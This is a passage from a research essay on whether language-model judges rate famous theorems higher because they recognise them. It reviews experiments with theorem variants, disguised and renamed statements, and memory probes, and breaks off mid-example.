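Gangloff's experiment is much larger and uses theorems instead of contest problems. It starts from theorems in Mathlib that mathematicians had named, put on a list or singled out as main results. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote eight variants of each theorem, two of each type: specializations, weakenings, trivial variants and generalizations. For the theorem that every natural number is a sum of four squares, a specialization might cover only even numbers, a weakening might allow five squares, and a trivial variant might write the squares in a different order. A generalization would extend the theorem to a wider class of objects.

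Gangloff kept only variants that Lean accepted as well-formed, that were not restatements of the original theorem, and that an automatic prover could prove when given the original as a hint. Of 21,486 variants, 13,420 passed the first two checks and 6,238 passed all three. This left 1,467 groups, each containing one original theorem and its proved variants, with a median of six candidates per group. Because every candidate is true, a judge can't find the original by rejecting false statements.

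The table shows the share of groups in which each method ranks the real theorem first. The profile is the weighted combination of statement and proof features from the Mathlib experiment. For this comparison, Gangloff fitted the weights to a separate set of real theorems and variants.

| Method | All variants | Trivial variants removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 21% | 26% |
| Judge | 34% | 45% |
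| Profile | 55% | 62% |
| Profile without the preceding text | 33% | not reported |

The judge chose the real theorem 45% of the time, which is well above chance but weak. Suppose the judge is s times as likely to choose the real theorem as any one variant. In a group with one real theorem and three variants, s / (s + 3) = 0.45, so s is about 2.5. With only one variant, the same judge would choose the real theorem 71% of the time.

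Comparing a theorem with its variants removes several advantages that a famous theorem normally has. All the candidates concern the same objects and belong to the same subfield, so a judge gains nothing by favouring prime numbers over obscure algebraic structures. The remaining difference is that the real theorem appears in a public library and perhaps in textbooks, while the variants are new, so remembering the exact statement should help the judge.

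We can work out how much memory would be needed to produce the score. Suppose the judge always chooses the real theorem when it recognizes it, and guesses otherwise. To reach 45%, it must recognize a share f of the theorems such that

f + (1 − f) × 0.26 = 0.45,

which gives f = 0.26. Gangloff's related comparison of the same theorems with ordinary lemmas includes 923 marked as main results, 474 named and only 114 listed. The listed theorems, which are the most reliably famous, make up roughly 8% of the set. Recognizing only those would raise the score to about 32%. Recognizing most of the named theorems as well could account for all of the judge's success, but a theorem can have a name without being well known.

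Reporting the judge's success separately for listed theorems and for theorems only marked as main results would give a better test of reliance on fame, because a judge that relies on fame should have a larger advantage on the listed ones. Gangloff gives this breakdown for the profile but not for the judge. The judge's score on the 114 listed theorems would also be uncertain by about 9 points either way.

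A judge that rates mostly by reputation could still get a low score on this test, because variants of a famous theorem are recognizable too. A model given the four-square theorem restricted to even numbers will probably still associate it with the original. If it then gives both statements a 9, fame has raised both ratings, but the ratings don't distinguish the original from the variant.

Three other issues complicate the result. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote the variants and is also the main judge, so if it favours text that it finds predictable, it may favour its own variants and pick out the real theorem less often than it otherwise would. The prover succeeded with about half of the specializations and weakenings but only a quarter of the generalizations, so more of the remaining variants claim less than the original, which makes them easier to reject. No mathematician compared the candidates,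 and some variants may be just as good as the real theorem, which was singled out in a library that didn't contain them.

### Clues in the text before a theorem

The profile's 62%, compared with the judge's 45%, comes mainly from a clue unrelated to the theorem's importance. Some of the profile's features measure how predictable a statement is to a language model given the preceding part of the file. A Mathlib file introduces the definitions and lemmas that its main theorem needs before stating the theorem, which makes the theorem easier to predict. A variant inserted at the same place is less predictable because the preceding material was written to lead up to the original theorem.

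Gangloff measured this effect by pairing the real theorems with ordinary lemmas from the same files. When the model scored both statements after the text preceding the real theorem, the theorem was less surprising in 70% of pairs. When the model scored each statement after its own preceding text, the figure fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Most of the apparent preference for real theorems therefore came from scoring the lemma in the theorem's position.

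The profile also relies mainly on this clue in the test with variants. The preceding-text features alone choose the real theorem in 54% of all groups, almost as often as the full profile. Without them, the profile chooses it in only 33%, about the same as the judge. A conjecture generator can't use this clue, because nobody has yet written a file leading up to the statement it proposes. The judge rates one statement at a time without the preceding text, so its 45% should be unaffected.

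The 33% is also less impressive than it looks. To check whether the profile captured what makes a theorem preferable, Gangloff fitted its weights without one type of variant and then tested them on that type. He also left out the features that count a statement's arguments, since those reveal how a variant was made. With these weights, the real theorem ranked above a weakening in 55% of pairs and above a generalization in 56%, but above a specialization in only 16%.

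The weights had learned how Qwen writes each type of variant. For example, a specialization usually has fewer arguments than the original. The judge wasn't trained on the variants, so it couldn't have learned these patterns, but it could still respond to differences in length or style. Similarly, when an experiment compares famous theorems with new ones, some of the difference in ratings may come from how the experimenter writes. The experimenter could rewrite both sets in the same style, or add old, obscure published theorems to the comparison. If the judge rates new statements below equally good obscure ones, something other than fame is affecting its ratings.

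In 65% of pairs, the judge preferred the theorem that mathematicians had singled out to an ordinary lemma. The full profile did so in 59% to 62%. Both statements in each pair are real and human-written, so they are free of Qwen's writing habits, and Gangloff matched most of the pairs for size. The result suggests that the judge has a modest ability to recognize a main result, although the singled-out theorem will usually also be better known.

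### Are human ratings free of fame?

If fame also raises people's ratings, comparing a judge's ratings with theirs can hide the effect of fame or even create misleading agreement. Suppose a mathematician and a judge each rate a known theorem by adding their own private opinion to the theorem's fame. If fame and the two opinions vary by the same amount and are unrelated, the two ratings have a correlation of 0.5. On newly written theorems, which have no fame, the correlation is zero. The experimenter would conclude that the judge had relied on fame, although the mathematician had relied on it just as much.

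The best-known poll of mathematical taste can't rule this out. *Are These the Most Beautiful?* (Wells, 1990) reports on a questionnaire in *The Mathematical Intelligencer* that asked readers to score 24 theorems from 0 to 10 for beauty. Wells averaged the scores from 68 of the 76 replies. Euler's identity, e^(iπ) = −1, ranked first, followed by Euler's formula relating the vertices, edges and faces of a polyhedron, and then the theorem that there are infinitely many primes.

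*The top 10 most beautiful theorems* describes the theorems in the poll as some of the best known in mathematics. Without obscure theorems for comparison, nobody can tell how much of a high score came from reputation. Beauty is also only one reason to value a theorem. The poll would be an especially poor test for a language model, because the ranking is available online and a model could repeat it.

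Euler's identity often comes first when people rate formulas. According to Physics World's *Beauty is in the eye of the mathematician*, mathematicians in a brain-imaging study by Semir Zeki and colleagues rated it beautiful more often than any other formula, and it was one of the most frequent nominations when the magazine's readers listed great equations. This may show that the formula is beautiful, or that people have learned to call it beautiful. The mathematician Keith Devlin writes that to someone with his training it is, "on the face of it, just a big yawn". He finds a deeper beauty in why the mystery disappears once one understands complex numbers. This is only one person's reaction, but it suggests that a formula's reputation can differ widely from an expert's fresh impression of it.

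Experts also treat some sources of fame as legitimate reasons for interest. In Quaresma and Graziani's 2026 survey, historical or pedagogical relevance was one of six aspects of interest. Gangloff lists the other five as simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness and aesthetic value. A theorem's place in history or teaching is closely tied to how often people write about it. An expert who considers this relevance is answering the question correctly, but the resulting rating is a poor standard for judging new statements.

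The way a survey chooses its theorems can add to the effect. *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry* (2024) describes a plan to survey a network of experts. They would recall a class or lecture in which they called a theorem interesting, name theorems they consider interesting, and give at least five adjectives explaining one of their choices. People can name only theorems they remember, and they remember the ones they teach. We can learn a lot from such answers about what experts mean by "interesting", but almost nothing about theorems that experts have overlooked.

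Agreement among experts doesn't rule out the influence of fame, because mathematicians share an education. Gangloff notes that agreement among the people who produced his Mathlib labels may reflect the theorems themselves or only what these people have learned to value together, so he looks for the same preferences in other communities. Weights fitted in Mathlib predict which Metamath theorems are on Wiedijk's list of 100 famous theorems almost as well as weights fitted in Metamath itself (AUROC 0.769 and 0.778). But the list is the same in both libraries, so the result shows that its theorems have similar structural features in two formal systems, not that two communities independently judged them to be important.

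The crowdsourced raters of contest problems probably knew of no reputations that could influence their ratings. But they aren't qualified to judge a theorem in algebraic geometry, and the mathematicians who understand such a theorem best usually also know what their colleagues think of it.

An experimenter can measure how much recognition affects human ratings. The olympiad survey asked contestants whether they had solved each problem before, and a survey about theorems could ask mathematicians whether they recognize each statement. Only some raters will recognize a theorem of middling fame, so their ratings can be compared with those of the raters who don't. Raters who recognize it may also know the area better and appreciate the theorem more for that reason, so all the raters should be specialists in the same area. If those who recognize the theorem still rate it higher, fame affects human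 ratings enough to distort any comparison with a model.

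## Can a model still recognize a reformulated theorem?

A newly written statement has no fame, but its mathematics also differs from that of a famous theorem. Reformulating a famous theorem changes only its form and keeps the mathematics. If the judge doesn't recognize the theorem, its reputation can't raise the rating. The method therefore depends on how often the judge fails to recognize reformulated theorems, which an experimenter has to measure.

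Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) made the most direct measurement in *TREAT*, where they disguised well-known theorems and asked six language models to name them. This study and the others below on disguise and memory measure recognition and recall, not ratings of importance. Gangloff's judge did rate importance, but it saw every theorem in its original form. No study seems to compare a judge's ratings of the same theorem with and without a disguise.

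### How to disguise a theorem

Mazdarani and Toxtli started with 2,456 pages from the English Wikipedia. They kept named results that they could write as a mathematical condition with explicit assumptions, and dropped duplicates, broad topics and results that the pages described only in prose. This left 737 theorems, all at least somewhat famous. GPT-5 Pro then wrote an average of 40 variants of each theorem and had to explain how to get from each variant back to the standard form.

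The variants change the formula as well as the wording. A witness encoding replaces a ≤ b with "there is an s ≥ 0 such that b = a + s". A residual form replaces F = 0 with |F|² = 0. An optimization identity replaces a ≤ b with the claim that the smallest value of (b − a − s)², over all s ≥ 0, is 0. A set-membership form replaces x = y with the claim that (x, y) belongs to the set of pairs with equal entries. An operator form replaces the equality of two functions with the claim that their difference has size zero. Other variants compare Fourier transforms, rewrite a count as a sum, or replace the theorem with an equivalent step from its proof.

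Some of these changes do little to disguise a theorem. The table applies three of them to Fermat's little theorem, where p is a prime and a is a positive whole number. The examples are invented.

| Form | Statement |
|---|---|
| Standard | aᵖ ≡ a (mod p) |
| Witness | There is a whole number k such that aᵖ = a + kp. |
| Optimization | The smallest value of (aᵖ − a − kp)² over all whole numbers k is 0. |
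| Counting | Among the strings of p letters from an alphabet of a letters, the number that use at least two different letters is a multiple of p. |

The witness version disguises the theorem very little, because it only spells out what the congruence means. The optimization version looks stranger, but removing the square and the minimum gives the witness version. Both still contain a prime p and the expression aᵖ − a, which are enough to identify the theorem.

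The counting version has no formula. There are aᵖ strings, and a of them repeat a single letter, which leaves aᵖ − a. A model could recognize the theorem by working this out or by remembering that a well-known proof of it counts exactly these strings. The more often people have written about a theorem, the more of its equivalent forms a model has probably seen.

### Are the disguised versions equivalent?

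TREAT formally requires the standard condition C and the variant V to be equivalent under the theorem's assumptions. This requirement is weak by itself, because C is true whenever the assumptions hold and is therefore equivalent to any other statement that is true under them. For a prime p, the statement "p has exactly two positive divisors" is equivalent to Fermat's little theorem in this sense. A useful variant also needs a short argument leading back to the original, which is why GPT-5 Pro's explanations matter.

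Gemini 3.1 Pro checked each variant and its explanation, and Mazdarani and Toxtli excluded any that it judged wrong, stronger, weaker or unclear. They then used Z3, an automatic logic solver, to look for a counterexample to the general pattern behind a variant, which would be a case satisfying

(C ∧ ¬V) ∨ (¬C ∧ V).

Z3 found none. This check is stricter than the formal requirement, because a pattern such as the witness encoding has to work for any a and b, not just for those in a true theorem. But Z3 could not fully check many of the variants that use analysis, probability or steps from a proof. The proof steps alone make up 415 of the 960 items in the main test.

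Mazdarani and Toxtli also inspected 100 variants by hand and found no errors. If the variants were independent, that result would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%. But the variants came from only ten theorems, so the true rate could be higher.

Machine-written rewordings can be much worse than this. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) audited 15 rewordings that changed a logical connective, such as "if and only if", and found that seven also changed the meaning.

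### How often the models named the theorem

Mazdarani and Toxtli chose theorems for the test by giving six models a list of names and asking which theorems they knew in standard form. They sampled 160 that all six claimed to know and used six variants of each, for a total of 960 items.

The prompt described the item as a transformed version of a known result, usually a named theorem, but gave no field or list of candidates. The model had to reply in JSON, a standard data format, with the theorem's name or "NONE", any alternative names, an explanation of the match, missing assumptions and a confidence score. The scoring accepted common variations of a name.

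| Model | Right theorem | Wrong theorem | No theorem named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 60.7% | 21.5% | 17.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.8% | 9.2% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.5% | 17.8% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.0% | 6.0% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 46.9% | 3.1% | 50.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 11.1% | 2.3% | 86.6% |

The best model recognized the original theorem in 583 of the 960 reformulated variants (60.7%). Because variants of the same theorem aren't independent, the margin of error is somewhere between 3 and 8 points. GPT-5 Pro wrote the variants, which may have helped a newer model from the same company. Stronger models have come out since and may well recognize more.

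Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, did as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that many of the reformulated theorems are easy to recognize. GPT-OSS's low score may reflect caution, since it was right 83% of the time when it did name a theorem. Qwen3 Coder broke the required format in a quarter of its replies, so its score probably understates how many theorems it recognized.

Recognition also varied by field. Gemini 3.1 Pro named 46% of the theorems in analysis, 50% in probability and information theory, 57% in algebra, 69% in number theory and 86% in combinatorics and graph theory. GPT-5.4 Pro did better in probability (65%) but worse in algebra (50%) and combinatorics (71%). The combinatorics figures are based on only seven theorems and the number theory figure on thirteen.

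The next table averages the six models' recognition rates for each group of transformations.

| Transformation | Items | Right theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Integral transform | 28 | 58.3% |
| Other structural changes | 62 | 53.0% |
| Operator or functional form | 55 | 50.3% |
| Counting | 135 | 45.2% |
| Step from a proof | 415 | 44.9% |
| Probability or expectation | 128 | 44.7% |
| Residual form | 10 | 43.3% |
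| Optimization identity | 125 | 37.9% |

Mazdarani and Toxtli don't give separate rates for witness encodings or set membership. Optimization identities were the hardest to recognize, but the rows don't cover the same theorems, so the theorems behind those identities may have been harder. GPT-OSS lowers every average in the table.

A more serious gap is that nobody showed the models the standard formulas without their names. If GPT-5.4 Pro could name only 70% of those formulas, the disguises barely affected recognition. If it could name nearly all of them, the disguises prevented recognition in more than a third of cases. The models' claims to know the theorems don't substitute for this test. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, found that models' reports of which of two people or products they knew better tracked general fame, not what the model could correctly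 recall.

A recognition rate of 61% is discouraging for a study of importance ratings, because a model that recognizes most of the disguised theorems can still draw on their reputations when rating them. The rate could be quite different for another model and set of theorems, so each study needs to measure its own.

### Testing the judge's memory

The simplest test is to show the judge the same statement and ask for the theorem's name, in a separate conversation so that the question can't influence the rating. The judge's explanation of its rating is no substitute, because it may leave out what influenced the rating. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that labels giving an answer's date or source changed judges' verdicts, but the judges' explanations rarely mentioned the labels.

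It also helps to ask twice, once freely and once with a list of candidates, because the open question alone can miss much of what a model can recognize. Ye (2026), in *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents*, replaced the names in companies' financial filings and gave models three passages from each company. Without a list, a Qwen model identified 65.6% of the companies and a DeepSeek model 79.2%. With a list, both identified about 92%.

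Candidates and hints can also produce false recognition, so the test needs statements for which the right answer is "none". Mazdarani and Toxtli made 960 by altering statements so that they looked like a known theorem but were wrong. When told the field, Gemma 3 27B named a theorem for 329 of them. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 Coder, given the same kind of hint, never did.

Invented concepts are another option. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) combined parts of real terms and names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and kept only those that never appeared in a text collection of over two trillion tokens. Six models treated an invented concept as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. Asking what a concept means presupposes that it exists, just as asking "What is this theorem called?" presupposes that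 the theorem has a name. It is better to ask whether the statement is a known result and to allow "no" as an answer.

An exact search would not be enough to show that a theorem is new, because the same theorem can be written in many notations. A specialist would also need to look for equivalent results.

False recognition matters most when a model merely claims to know a statement. Suppose it claims to recognize 70% of disguised theorems and 30% of invented ones. If it makes false claims at the same rate about theorems it doesn't know, the share R that it really recognizes satisfies

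R + (1 − R) × 0.30 = 0.70,

so R is about 57%. A correct name needs less correction because a model is unlikely to guess it by luck.

Li and Shi use a stricter standard that would suit theorems without well-known names. They count an entity as recognized only if the reply includes a specific, correct fact that nobody could infer from the question. For a theorem, that fact could be who proved it or which later result depends on it. Saying that a theorem about primes is useful in number theory would not count. On Li and Shi's scale from 0 to 1, invented people and products scored at most 0.02, while invented papers scored 0.06 because their titles allowed some lucky guesses.

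A third probe asks the model to complete a text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it in *FormalTCS* to check whether models had memorized the computer science papers in their benchmark. They removed titles, authors, venues, theorem numbers and citations, then gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 the beginning of a theorem, the beginning of a proof, or a short description of a result, and asked for the rest. The models couldn't search the web. Their replies were less than 9.6% similar to the missing text, by a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

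FormalTCS treats this as a sign of low risk but acknowledges that failing to reproduce a passage doesn't prove that a model never trained on it. Its measure is designed to detect copied wording, so a model that knows a theorem well could score lower by completing it in its own words. A model could also complete a statement correctly by working out what must follow. A rating study should therefore compare famous theorems with new ones that are equally easy to complete, and have someone check the mathematics as well as the wording.

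### Familiarity without a name

A judge that passes all these tests may still recognize a theorem. In TREAT, the models' first answers left out much of their knowledge of the theorems, and a second attempt often succeeded after the first had failed. Qwen3 Coder's score rose from 46.9% to 77.5% when it got another try with the theorem's field as a hint, and to 74.9% when it was only asked to try again. Some of that gain probably came from fixing replies in the wrong format. Gemma 3 12B had no such problem, and the field hint raised its score from 52.8% to 70.1%.

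Asking models to list the theorems they know is even less reliable. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models for such lists and used the number of rarely listed theorems to estimate how many more each model could name. The estimated total was 1,331 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters but only 241 for the far larger DeepSeek-V3, so these can't be good estimates of what the two models know.

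A model's internal activity can contain information that its answers don't. *Inside-Out* (2025) found that scores computed from inside three models identified correct answers to factual questions better than scores based on their outputs, by 40% on average. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), internal activity separated famous athletes from obscure ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00. By the strictest standard, the smallest model tested could not answer correctly about any of 42 well-known entities, yet its internal activity distinguished known entities from unknown ones. If a model's internal activity distinguishes famous theorems in a similar way, the model could rate a famous theorem higher even if it couldn't answer any questions about the theorem's history.

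Those models were given the athletes' names, whereas a disguised theorem has to be recognized from its content. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) comes closer to this case by giving three small models descriptions of 200 everyday objects without naming them. The study compared a model's internal state after each description with its states for the right name and for ten other names. In Phi-3-mini, the right name matched about equally well whether the model failed to produce it (average score 0.63) or succeeded (0.61), where chance is 0.27. A second test copied the internal state into another prompt and measured how much more likely the right name became. The effect was weaker, but still present, for names the models had failed to produce. The study's methods did not all give the same result, and everyday objects are much simpler than theorems.

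Some evidence also suggests that vague familiarity has little effect on ratings. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that judges' apparent preference for their own selections was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the selections' quality and each judge's strictness. Labelling identical material as the judge's own or another model's did change the scores. If the same holds for theorems, a judge that can't identify a theorem may be mostly unaffected by its reputation. This is plausible but needs testing.

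Even clear recognition may not raise a rating. Ye expected models shown company names to spend more of their research on the company whose future revenue they recalled better. DeepSeek instead shifted its research towards the other company, and Qwen showed no clear change. An experimenter can use a recognition test to find where fame might influence the ratings, but not to determine how strongly or in which direction.

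### What the disguise does to the theorem

Disguising a theorem well can make its statement worse. "The smallest value of (aᵖ − a − kp)² over all whole numbers k is 0" is an ugly way to state Fermat's little theorem. A mathematician who had never seen the theorem could reasonably give this version a lower rating, and so could a judge unaffected by fame. The olympiad contestants surveyed by Mishra and colleagues often said they found a problem interesting because its statement was simple and elegant.

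It is reasonable to ask a judge to rate the result and ignore how it is written when the reformulation is a witness encoding, which any reader can undo in a moment. This is less reasonable for a distant equivalent, since all theorems with the same assumptions are formally equivalent. Mathematicians value a theorem partly because its statement makes something easy to see or use, and a reformulation can even improve it. For example, some readers will prefer the version of Fermat's theorem about strings of letters because it suggests why the theorem is true.

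Disguising a theorem also changes measurable properties that correlate with importance. In Gangloff's study of Mathlib, mathematicians tended to select theorems whose proofs were long relative to their statements. That ratio alone gave AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.69. A theorem with a 600-symbol proof and a 20-symbol statement has a ratio of 30. A disguise that lengthens the statement to 60 symbols cuts the ratio to 10, although the result is the same. However, a long statement doesn't by itself suggest that a theorem is unimportant, since listed theorems tend to have long statements.

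Translating a theorem into the language of another field may hide it better than rearranging its formula. *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?* (2026) tested embedding models on 270 pairs of equivalent statements from different fields. These models turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare them, and they grouped the statements by field rather than by meaning. A language model may still recognize the theorem, because it can reason about statements in addition to comparing them.

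Translation often changes how general a theorem is. In *Objects Without Morphisms*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate statements between neighbouring fields. When the target language was more general, 60.6% of the translations covered more cases than the original. For example, a module is like a vector space except that its scalars need not allow division. The theorem "every vector space has a basis" becomes false if "vector space" is simply replaced with "module". A correct translation has to add that the scalars form a field, which guarantees division. Only 21.6% of the models' translations stated the condition they needed.

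Translation in the other direction made 28.3% of the statements narrower. A lower rating for one of these may be correct, because a result that covers fewer cases is usually worth less. Telling the models to state every necessary condition raised the share of statements that did so to 89.2%, but the models then also kept conditions that the new wording had made redundant. These redundant conditions make a statement clumsier without changing what it covers.

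Finally, the judge may not understand the disguised version. Thomas and Thomas asked nine models whether theorems were true, first in their standard wording and then in equivalent ones. Every model got 43 of the theorems right in the standard wording. Of those 43, Claude Haiku 4.5 got at least one rewording wrong for 18 theorems, and DeepSeek V3 did so for two. A judge that misreads a statement can't assess its importance, so the rating may fall for a reason unrelated to fame or merit.

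A rating study can check whether the judge understands the disguised statement by asking it to explain the statement or apply it to an example. To find out how much merit the disguise has removed, mathematicians need to rate the two versions and say whether they recognize the theorem. Each mathematician should see only one version, so that nobody repeats an earlier rating.

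## What renaming a statement does and does not show

Renaming disguises a statement less than reformulation does. The experimenter replaces its identifiers with meaningless ones but keeps its logical form, so the theorem remains equally strong and general. A program can do this in seconds, and for formal statements a proof assistant can check that the old proof still works.

However, a theorem may be recognizable from its logical form alone. For example, two rules define addition of whole numbers: a + 0 = a and a + S(b) = S(a + b), where S(b) is the number after b. If q stands for addition, w for S and z for zero, the rules become q(a, z) = a and q(a, w(b)) = w(q(a, b)). A mathematician would probably still recognize them and then read q(a, b) = q(b, a) as the commutative law.

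As with reformulation, a limited search found no experiment on how renaming affects ratings of importance. Researchers have instead measured whether renaming makes models worse at proving theorems, writing specifications or solving problems, and they often treat a lower score as a sign that the model remembered the original. But both scores and ratings can fall for other reasons, so a drop in a famous theorem's rating after renaming would not prove that recognition had raised the original rating.

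### Scrambled names in elementary arithmetic

Rules like the two above are the starting point of the Natural Number Game, a tutorial in which players prove the basic facts of arithmetic in Lean. In *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, Li (2026) scrambled the identifiers in the game's 68 theorems, including the names of operators, axioms and earlier results. At noise level λ, Li replaced each character with a random one with probability λ^2.5, and also inserted and deleted some characters. The replacement probability is about 2% at level 0.2, 28% at level 0.6 and 100% at level 1.

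Each model received the scrambled definitions, the earlier theorems and the permitted proof steps, which were all it needed. It tried every theorem five times at each of six noise levels, from 0 to 1, and Lean checked the proofs. Li tested whether success rates and response times differed between noise levels by more than chance would explain. The table gives the p-values, which are the probabilities of differences at least as large as those observed if the noise level had no effect.

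| Model | Success rate (p) | Response time (p) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.024 | 0.0004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.157 | below 0.0001 |
| GPT-5 | 0.086 | 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 0.308 | below 0.0001 |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved fewer theorems when the names were made meaningless, and all five models took longer. Li shows the sizes of these changes only in a graph, and a p-value doesn't measure how large a change is.

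Li concludes that the other three models, which reason at length before answering, kept the same accuracy. That conclusion is too strong because GPT-5's accuracy may well have changed too. Differences as large as GPT-5's would occur by chance only about 9% of the time.

Li also concludes that the two general models had relied on matching familiar names. That is possible, but partial scrambling sometimes did more damage than complete scrambling. If lost recognition were the only problem, complete scrambling should do the most damage, because it leaves nothing of the old names. A name that is almost right therefore seems to be a distraction too.

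The theorems were probably also still recognizable, because scrambling the names preserves the structure of arithmetic, as Li acknowledges. No model translated the names back or mentioned Peano's axioms, the standard rules for whole numbers, but that is only weak evidence that no model recognized the theorems.

### How scores fall without memory

Names also carry information that readers legitimately use. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the identifiers in computer programs and asked models to predict the programs' output. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on one benchmark and from 85.4% to 71.2% on another, although the programs' behavior was unchanged. Le and colleagues take this as evidence that the benchmarks reward memorized naming patterns.

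However, even a reader who had never seen the original program would make more mistakes with some of the new names. One method used long strings of characters that look alike, and another used misleading names, such as compute_max for a function that adds numbers.

In *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) tested whether a drop after renaming indicates memory. They used TLA+, a language in which engineers describe how a system may behave so that a program called a model checker can look for design errors. In each task, a language model reads an English description of a system and writes the TLA+ specification. Bisharat and colleagues renamed the identifiers in 111 tasks, and the model checker confirmed that each renamed reference specification still passed its checks.

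Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a correct specification 28.3% of the time for the original tasks and 18.2% of the time for the renamed ones. GPT-5 fell from 9.2% to 7.0%. The usual interpretation would be that about a third of Claude's successes on the original tasks came from memorization.

Most of the drop came from the grading. The benchmark checks each answer with a file that refers to parts of the specification by name, and in 78 of the 111 tasks the description leaves out at least one of those names. In one task, the file checks for a property called TypeOK, which a model can guess because many TLA+ authors use that name, but after renaming it checks for Octvcq, which a model could not guess.

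On these 78 tasks, Opus's score fell from 11.3% to zero. This drop accounts for about 8 of the 10 points it lost overall. On the 33 tasks that state every required name, its score fell from 68.5% to 61.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Bisharat and colleagues then graded the same answers by behaviour, checking whether each specification describes the same system as the reference, whatever its parts are called. On the 90 tasks where this grading works, Opus scored 38.4% with the original names and 35.3% with the new ones, a drop of 3.1 points (95% interval −0.9 to 7.3). GPT-5 scored 10.9% with both sets of names.

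A direct test of memory did not predict the losses either. Bisharat and colleagues showed Opus the beginning of each published file and asked it to continue. For 46 of the 111 files, its continuation shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the real text. Under the original grading, Opus lost 8.7 points on those tasks and 11.1 points on the rest. If memory explained the losses, the first figure should be the larger one, although the difference is well within chance. The test is also rather crude, since Opus produced equally long matches for 25 of the renamed files, which exist nowhere online.

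### Tasks a model has and hasn't seen

Nobody outside the companies knows which specifications were in the training data for Opus and GPT-5. Bisharat and colleagues therefore trained two copies of an open model, Gemma 4 31B, each on a different half of the tasks, so that every task was familiar to one copy and new to the other. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, graded by behaviour.

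| Task | Original names | New names | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the copy's training set | 22.0 | 17.1 | 4.9 |
| Not in its training set | 14.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 |

If new names lower performance by the same amount on both kinds of task, the part of the drop due to the extra training is 4.9 − 1.3 = 3.6 points, a difference-in-differences estimate. Its interval, −0.9 to 8.2, includes zero, so the effect of memory on correctness remains uncertain.

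A second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, lost 4.9 points on tasks outside its training set (2.0 to 8.4), and its loss was 3.3 points larger on tasks it had trained on (−0.2 to 7.3). Bisharat and colleagues attribute the 4.9 points entirely to the difficulty of working with new names. That may overstate the difficulty, because the specifications came from public repositories and Qwen may have seen some of them before the experiment. The difficulty also seems to vary by model, since Gemma's loss of 1.3 points could be chance.

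Renaming did not erase what the models had learned. Training on a task raised Qwen's score by 7.6 points with the original names and by 4.2 points with the new ones. Training also made the reference specification more predictable to the model, and about half of that gain remained after renaming. A model whose score stays the same after renaming may therefore still be using its memory of the original.

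Bisharat and colleagues conclude that a drop after renaming can't by itself show memorization, because it combines the effects of memory, the added difficulty of new names and any grading that depends on names. Their data support this well, although exactly how much difficulty new names add is uncertain. Ratings have no answer key, so the grading problem doesn't apply to them, but the other two effects still do.

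### Larger drops for problems in longer circulation

In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used comparison groups to study contest problems. They had GPT-5 turn each problem into a template with a program that computes the answer, then generated new versions with different numbers, names and wording. Like the hand-written contest variants discussed earlier, these versions change much more than names. Six auditors with PhDs checked the competition-level versions and accepted all of them. The table gives the average accuracy of 16 models.

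| Problems | Original | Fresh version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.4 |

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is hard, and its problems circulate widely. Accuracy fell twice as far on the 2024 problems as on the 2025 problems, which had been public for a year less. Beyond-AIME is at least as hard but much less widely used, and its scores hardly changed. The drop on AIME 2024 was 13.2 points larger than the drop on Beyond-AIME, a difference Cheng and colleagues attribute to familiarity.

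GSM8K, a set of school problems, is even better known than AIME, yet models' scores on it didn't fall. Models can solve nearly all of these problems without help from memory, so losing that help doesn't lower their scores. Similarly, a theorem that deserves the top rating on its merits could keep that rating when renamed.

Part of the AIME drop may have other causes. AIME answers are always whole numbers from 0 to 999, which helps a solver catch mistakes. But one fresh version of a 2024 problem has the answer 11,748 and is in Spanish. Changes like these could make the fresh versions harder even for a model that had never seen the originals. Beyond-AIME corrects for this only if the same process makes its problems harder by the same amount.

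Comparing the two AIME years is more convincing, because the problems are of the same kind and the edits were similar in size. The fresh versions are also about equally hard, with models scoring 70% and 72%, while models score about 5 points higher on the older originals. However, each year has only 30 problems, and the reported intervals cover variation between models, not between problems. A 70-point drop in accuracy on just three problems, for some unrelated reason, would lower the year's average by 7 points.

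Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when two other models wrote the fresh versions, so it is less likely to be an artifact of the rewriting. Something unusual about the 2024 problems could still explain it. The researchers suggest repeating the test with a problem set published after every model's training cutoff, where familiarity should cause no drop.

### The comparison a rating study needs

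For ratings, the corresponding design uses famous and obscure theorems, each with its original names and with new ones. The estimate is

(famous original − famous renamed) − (obscure original − obscure renamed).

Suppose a judge gives these average ratings on a scale from 0 to 9. All the numbers are invented.

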